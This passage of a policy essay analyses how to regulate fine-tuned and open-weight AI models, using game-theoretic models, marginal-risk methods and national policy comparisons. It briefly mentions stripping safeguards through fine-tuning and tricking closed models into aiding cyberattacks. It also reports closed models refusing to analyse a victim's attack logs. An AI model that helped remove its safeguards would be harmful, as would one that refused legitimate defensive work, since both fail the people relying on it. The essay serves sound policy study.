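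This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a deal that would help both. Regulation solves this by acting as a commitment device, which makes a promise impossible to break or penalizes breaking it. In the example, each player would pay up to 0.0625 to have the rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, whereas the firms in the earlier models of background threats took voluntary action to prevent regulation.

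An enforceable contract could have the same effect if it set a safety level as well as a revenue split. The developer of a closed model could write such a contract and end access for a specialist that didn't meet the safety level. The developer of an open-weight model could put the same condition in its licence, but would have trouble detecting violations.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems about this game that hold whenever both players get a share of the revenue. First, there is always some floor on the specialist alone, set below the safety level the product would reach without rules, that reduces final safety. Second, there is always a pair of floors, one for each player and slightly above what they would do without rules, that raises safety and makes both players better off. The proof raises the specialist's floor by twice as much as the developer's,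 so that each does the same amount of extra work.

A fuller version of the game includes a second quality, performance, which also costs money and earns revenue. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak floor on the specialist can still backfire in this fuller game if each player meets this condition:

*k* < the smallest of √(*ab*), *as*/*p* and *bp*/*s*

Here *a* and *b* are the costs of performance work and safety work, *p* and *s* are the revenue from each, and *k* measures how much doing one raises the cost of the other. If the other four all equal 1, *k* must be below 1. The condition ensures that, without any rule, both players would put some money into both performance and safety. It always holds when the two kinds of work don't affect each other's cost, or when one makes the other cheaper. If the market would pay for no safety, a floor cannot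 reduce safety because there is none to lose.

The problem remains even if the players can renegotiate the split after they learn of the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with three common bargaining methods, and weak floors backfired under all three. With the 0.49 floor, for example, the split that maximises the players' combined gain gives the developer about 88 percent of the revenue. The developer then invests 0.245 and the specialist gains nothing, but final safety is still 0.49.

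### What this means for the choice of rule

In the model, having no rule is better than having a weak rule on modifiers alone, and well-set rules on both developers and modifiers are better than either. A minimum standard for the developer alone never reduces safety in the model, although it may achieve less than minimum standards for both.

Adding a weak duty on developers is not enough. If the developer in the example had a floor of 0.1 and the specialist a floor of 0.49, the developer would cut its safety level from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product would still end up at 0.49. The EU's AI Act places duties on both model developers and product makers, but that alone doesn't show that the duties are strict enough.

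The danger is greatest when the legal minimum is slightly below what firms already achieve. Legislators can easily set it there, because a rule based on current practice attracts less opposition and is easier to defend as affordable. They may also think the rule can do no harm because most firms already comply.

The result doesn't clearly support relying on existing law either. In the game, "no rule" means that the specialist has no required safety level. Negligence law does require care, and it falls more heavily on modifiers than on upstream developers. If courts came to expect a modest safety test from modifiers and very little from developers, the standard of care could act like a weak rule on modifiers alone. Guidance that courts or large customers adopted could have the same effect. Laufer and colleagues did not model either possibility.

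### How well the assumptions fit modified models

The game treats safety as a single number, so the specialist can always make up for work the developer skips. Real safety work is less interchangeable. A company that makes a legal assistant can train it not to invent court cases, but it probably cannot remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens from the underlying model. If the developer skipped that work, the product could meet the legal minimum and still be more dangerous than one would expect from its safety number.

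Specialists in the game can only add safety, but experiments by Seth and colleagues showed that fine-tuning often weakens it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and leave it for later research. If fine-tuning destroyed most of the developer's safeguards, the modifier would have to rebuild them anyway, so the final product would suffer less if the developer did less safety work.

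The assumption that safety earns revenue is reasonable for a coaching app whose customers would leave if it gave harmful advice. It is much weaker for harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, because customers may pay nothing extra to prevent it. Without a rule, the players would do little to prevent such harm, so there would be less safety effort for a weak rule to reduce.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that nobody breaks the rule, but we can use their formulas to calculate what happens if some modifiers do. Suppose a developer supplies many specialists, with its total revenue and costs unchanged, and half of the specialists ignore the 0.49 floor without being punished. The developer's best choice is then to cut its own safety level to 0.125. Products from specialists that comply reach 0.49, while the others reach 0.375. The average is about 0.43, which is lower than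 with full compliance or no rule. This matters because authorities would struggle to check thousands of modifiers.

The same calculation supports keeping rules on modifiers narrow. If specialists bound by the 0.49 floor brought in less than 8 percent of the developer's revenue, the developer would not change its behaviour, because cutting safety would save it less than the revenue it would lose on its other products.

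The theorems also apply only if the developer receives some of the revenue from the final product, and many open-weight developers receive none. When the developer's share in the example falls from a half to a tenth, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 reduce safety, by at most 5 percent instead of 25. A developer with no share would invest nothing in safety even without a rule. Real open-weight developers do invest in safety, so they must have other reasons.

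One possible reason is reputation. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) present a related model in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They assume that a more open developer gives up shared revenue and gains reputation as the final product improves. Such a developer would still benefit from others' work, so it might still rely on them. But Qiu and colleagues model performance and openness, not safety, so they don't establish whether a weak safety rule would backfire.

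Some open-weight developers earn money from the people who adapt their models. Alibaba, for example, charges customers to host and run its Qwen models (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). Developers can also earn money by selling customers computing power for fine-tuning, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). This could make the problem worse, because a developer that did less safety work could sell its customers the extra computing power they would need to make up for it.

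Finally, the game does not include malicious modifiers. A person who wants a harmful model gets no revenue from safety and will not comply with a floor. If a developer reduced its own precautions because it expected law-abiding specialists to compensate, malicious users could cause harm more easily. The loss of safety would be larger for a closed model, where the developer's monitoring can stop these users, than for an open-weight model, whose safeguards they could remove anyway.

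### A model in which weak rules do not backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result with one developer and several competing firms that use its model. The firms lose money when the model makes mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice. The developer invests in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm, and then the firms do their own safety training. Under these assumptions, a weak minimum safety requirement for the firms changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces investment by either side.

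The main reason is that Tsoy's firms aim for a target level of safety and add whatever the developer leaves out. If they want a level of 100 and the developer provides 40, they add 60. If it provides only 10, they add 90. A legal floor of 80 makes no difference, because the firms would reach 100 anyway. The specialist in the original game adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a cut by the developer lowers final safety unless a law makes the specialist do more. Tsoy's developer also has a reason not to cut back, since a safer model saves its customers work and the developer can negotiate a higher fee for it.

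Which model is closer to reality depends on how modifiers decide when to stop working on safety. A company that keeps repairing its AI model until it passes a fixed test behaves like Tsoy's firms, and one that spends a set budget on safety behaves more like the original specialist. Nobody has measured which is more common. Many careless modifiers do neither, because they don't know they have a safety problem.

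Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. He warns that very strict rules could lead firms to stop using the AI model or drive its developer out of the market. But in both models, a minimum safety standard for the upstream developer does not reduce final safety as long as everyone stays in the market. Tsoy finds that without such a standard the developer may invest too little in safety, because its work benefits every customer and the fees it negotiates do not fully compensate it for that work.

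Liability may correct this less effectively than a floor. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to the developer leaves safety investment unchanged, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. An open-weight developer that charges no fee cannot recover the cost this way, so it might invest more in safety or withhold the weights.

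## Waiting for evidence before making rules

Tsoy's model and the one by Laufer and colleagues differ on weak rules, and nobody has measured which better describes real modifiers. A government facing this kind of uncertainty could issue guidance and rely on existing law, then decide about binding rules once it knows more.

### Four premises

The case for waiting rests on four claims:

1. The risk is uncertain. Modified models might cause serious harm or very little.
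2. Binding rules are expensive, and hard to undo if they turn out to be unnecessary.
3. Better evidence will arrive if the government waits.
4. The government will still have time to make a rule once the evidence arrives.

Experiments show that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, but investigators have traced almost no harm to a modified model, so the risk remains uncertain. People also fear different things, according to an argument summarised in law professor Nita Farahany's newsletter. Someone worried about bias will want open weights that researchers can examine, while someone worried about catastrophe will want closed ones, and the evidence doesn't settle the matter for either.

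Rules do cost money, but they are easier to undo than this argument suggests. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses before they applied. Some effects outlast a rule, since a small firm that closed because of it may not reopen. Releasing a model is harder to undo, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

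Whether evidence arrives, and whether it arrives in time, depends largely on what governments do while they wait.

### When waiting costs more than acting

Suppose a rule on modifying AI models would cost 10 a year, in any unit, and prevent all the harm that modified models do. That harm is either 100 a year or nothing, and one year of waiting will show which.

The government should act now if the chance that modification is harmful is above the break-even point of 10 percent. At 20 percent, waiting causes 20 in expected harm and saves 10. At 5 percent, waiting causes only 5 in expected harm and still saves 10, so the government should wait.

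Now suppose that weights released during the year keep doing harm for five years, whatever the government does later. At a 5 percent chance, the expected harm from waiting is 5 percent of 500, or 25, so the government should act now after all. The break-even chance falls to 2 percent.

An unnecessary rule can also persist. Politics might keep a rule in force for five years even if evidence showed after the first year that it was useless. In that case, if there is a 5 percent chance that the rule is needed, the expected cost of acting now is 48: 10 for the first year, plus a 95 percent chance of wasting another 40 over the next four.

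| Chance that modification is harmful | How long the first year's releases do harm | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting if the rule can end after a year | Cost of acting if an unnecessary rule lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | One year | 20 | 10 | 42 |
| 5 percent | One year | 5 | 10 | 48 |
| 5 percent | Five years | 25 | 10 | 48 |
| 20 percent | Five years | 100 | 10 | 42 |

A government can reduce the drawbacks of early action by giving a rule an expiry date. With an expiry date, acting early becomes better than waiting in two of the four cases in the table.

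The result also depends on how well the rule works. Malicious modifiers may ignore it, and many upstream developers are abroad. If the rule prevented only a quarter of the harm, the harm from waiting in the third row would fall from 25 to about 6, and the government should wait. An argument for acting early therefore has to specify the rule and what it would prevent.

### Marginal risk

Even if criminals use modified models, a rule on modification helps only if they would have done less damage without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to study this added risk, called marginal risk. The paper covers open-weight models in general, but its method also suits modified ones. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps, shown here with the example of criminals who fine-tune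 a model to break into hospital networks.

1. Specify the threat: who the attackers are, what skills they have, and how they would use the model.
2. Measure the existing risk: how often such attackers already break into hospitals without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as software updates and network monitoring.
4. Present evidence of how much the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Hospitals might use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses.
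6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The fourth step needs several comparisons. Suppose testers break into 30 percent of simulated hospital networks with the modified model, 28 percent with the original, 27 percent with a closed model they have tricked into helping, and 10 percent with ordinary hacking tools. The modified model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over ordinary tools but by only 2 over the original, so a rule that stopped every modification would leave most of the added risk in place. If the original refused to help and attackers succeeded only 12 percent of the time with it, the 30 percent rate would be a strong argument for a rule, provided they did no better by tricking the closed model.

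Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Studies with seemingly conflicting results had often covered different steps or made different assumptions. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations didn't systematically compare open models with the alternatives.

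OpenAI's test of its gpt-oss models is a partial exception. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave extra weight to what the model added to existing technology because it could do little once the model was released. It compared a version it had deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful with closed models and with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It did not fine-tune the rivals in the same way, though an attacker could have, so the comparison may have overstated what gpt-oss added.

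Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise attackers' success by 2 points, each increase looks almost harmless, but together they add 20 points. Researchers can avoid this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed starting date.

A similar problem affects the 2026 framework's proposal to match precautions to how far a model trails the best closed models. Releases well behind them would get only simplified evaluation and self-governance. But a model a year behind may still be dangerous if the best models have improved quickly.

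### The American decision to watch and wait

The fullest official case for waiting is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA received 332 public comments and considered three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them and preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be.

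NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology or smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already released. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

One of its reasons for not restricting releases was that a ban would stop researchers and regulators from learning about the models. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't apply to a rule that requires testing, because testing would produce evidence.

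NTIA acknowledged two problems with its approach. Most research examines models that are already public, so evidence justifying a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous weights had been released. The government also lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

Its answer was to watch closed models for early warnings. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. AISI's estimate for cyber capability in July 2026, described earlier, implies a runway of four to seven months. California's SB 53, a fairly modest law, took effect about a year after it was introduced. A legislature that starts work when a closed model first shows a dangerous skill will probably be too late, unless it has already given a regulator the power to act.

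Like NIST's draft guidance, the report covers models with tens of billions of parameters, so it misses many modified versions. It acknowledges, though, that some smaller models are highly capable.

Federal policy has since moved towards promoting openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become the world's standard. The White House order of June 2026 then created the voluntary review described earlier, and in August officials showed companies the details. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan left out open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cited people familiar with the plan as saying that it covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber skills, though open-weight models might be reviewed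 later if their capabilities jumped.

This exemption is hard to reconcile with NTIA's reasoning because it leaves out the models that nobody can restrict after release. Government scientists test some open-weight models after release, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These tests help defenders prepare but come too late to change what people can download.

### Britain, Japan, Australia and India

In its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five general principles without new legislation. It feared that laws passed too early would burden businesses and soon be out of date. In February 2024 it accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but wanted to understand the risks better first. A new government promised legislation that July, and in March 2025 Williams and colleagues still expected a bill, but none had appeared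 by the end of that year. Britain moved faster on AI models built to produce child sexual abuse material, where the harm was clear.

Japan relied on guidelines for businesses until May 2025, when it passed a law to promote AI. The law imposes no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise those responsible. Officials wanted to encourage investment and thought existing laws could handle most risks. Investigations could still help a government that is waiting for evidence, if it uses them to find out which model caused the harm.

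In September 2024, Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and published a voluntary version for use in the meantime. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory version until a review had identified the gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the proposed separate mandatory rules and relied instead on existing law and a new AI safety institute. The government's reasons were mainly economic and legal, rather than new measurements showing that the risk was low.

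In March 2024 India's technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering undertested AI models, but it withdrew the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups objected. Guidelines published in November 2025 concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage because existing laws covered many of the risks. They also recommended a national database of AI incidents. In February 2026 India adopted binding rules on labelling synthetic images, sound and video, whose harms were already visible.

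Britain and India both made exceptions to their general policy for harms they could see. Waiting for evidence is supposed to work this way, but it makes governments more likely to act on harms that leave obvious victims and images. If a modified model helps someone plan a cyberattack, there may be no sign that anyone modified it.

### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm officials in Washington. Some accused Chinese companies of distilling their models from American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the US to put some Chinese companies on a trade blacklist and reported that Beijing was apparently considering export limits of its own.

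On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined after the first day, but Anthropic did not.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in models they can inspect. They ask the government to pay for shared evaluation tools, avoid "premature restrictions", and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

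They also concede that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse", which weakens their standard. If nobody can trace a modified model, its harm will rarely be demonstrated, however common it is. If nobody can reverse a release, a rule adopted after harm is demonstrated will come too late for models already released.

Nvidia's argument that open weights help defenders is stronger. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models instead. Open weights were valuable because Hugging Face didn't need a supplier's permission. But one incident doesn't show that defenders generally gain more than attackers, and closed-model developers could reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders fuller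 access.

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it too would suffer from AI-made biological weapons.

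Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, he says, an attacker with a capable model might make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He thinks tests should establish how dangerous open models are and whether anyone can reduce the danger.

Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. David Sacks, the president's adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Techdirt (2026) argues that testing already catches dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, so action against distillation hurts cheaper rivals without improving safety. It also warns that mandatory testing can become a formality that only large companies can afford.

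The claim about distillation goes too far. If distillation helps open models catch up sooner, restricting it could give defenders more time, though Amodei's case for restricting it is mainly about competition with the Chinese state. The worry about the cost of testing is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on where the government sets the exemption and who pays for the tests.

An article in Tech Policy Press criticizes the letter. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but says the campaign "overshot its mark". It argues that opposing a ban is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

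Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models of any kind. The Next Web points out that when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the company complained that similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere. The signatories make much the same argument for open weights.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to do while evidence is missing. The signatories would let developers release models until someone demonstrates harm, and Amodei would require developers to test first. His approach has the advantage of producing some of the missing evidence about modified models, but only if developers also test fine-tuned versions, which his statement does not mention.

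Hedlin suggests that the US government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, to be paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. This approach suits a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach, such as safeguards that survive fine-tuning. But it would not stop anyone from releasing an unsafe model in the meantime.

### What a year of waiting could teach

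A year without a recorded disaster is reassuring only if investigators would probably have noticed one. Suppose, as in the worked example, that there is a 20 percent chance that modification is harmful, and that if it is, modified models contribute to 20 serious incidents a year. If investigators recognise the modified model in one case out of ten, they have a 12 percent chance of missing all 20. A year with no recognised cases would then cut the estimated chance of harm from 20 to about 3 percent, and the government could reasonably keep waiting.

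If investigators recognise only one case in 50, they would miss all 20 about two-thirds of the time. A year with no recognised cases would therefore lower the estimate only to 14 percent, which is still above the 10 percent break-even point. The government should then adopt the rule anyway, having risked a year of harm by waiting.

Waiting for evidence would be more useful if incident reports were better. Each report should name the model and version, say whether anyone had changed its weights or tools, and record whether the original model refuses the request that the modified one fulfilled. Police who seize a computer could preserve the model file for this comparison. Public databases of AI incidents draw largely on press coverage, which seldom includes these details. Laws in the EU and California require developers of advanced models to report some incidents, but they don't require this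 of most people who modify models. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could also be required to report incidents, which would help with honest businesses but not with criminals.

Tests of modified models can provide evidence before anyone is hurt. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions many harmful versions, but their availability does not show how much they add to an attacker's abilities. A government laboratory could test the hundred most downloaded modified versions every three months and compare them with their originals, with closed models and with a fixed baseline. Researchers have run individual studies of this kind, and OpenAI tested one model of its own, but no government appears to publish such tests regularly.

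A government also needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it act. Otherwise it can respond to each new finding by asking for more evidence. NTIA proposed that officials choose an indicator for each risk, a threshold, and a set of possible responses. In NTIA's sample table, the government would do nothing if a model enabled only people with a specialised doctorate to make a weapon and the materials were heavily regulated. If someone with a bachelor's degree could make one with materials from an unregulated supplier, officials would consider restricting the weights, restricting the materials, or controlling how customers fine-tune closed models.

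NTIA offered this only as a template, and the government has not published a working version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model, because a single comparison at release cannot establish how much harm may follow. The American review reportedly allows for re-examining open models whose capabilities increase sharply, but its criteria are secret, so developers cannot plan for them and outsiders cannot tell when officials have ignored one. Companies publish thresholds in their safety frameworks, but they can change them.

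For open weights, the trigger would have to depend on closed models to leave any time to respond. For example, a law could require a regulator to decide, within 60 days of a closed model passing a set test of cyberattack skill, whether open models with the same skill need conditions on their release. If open models reached that skill four months after the closed model, developers would have about two months to comply. No government is known to have adopted such a trigger.
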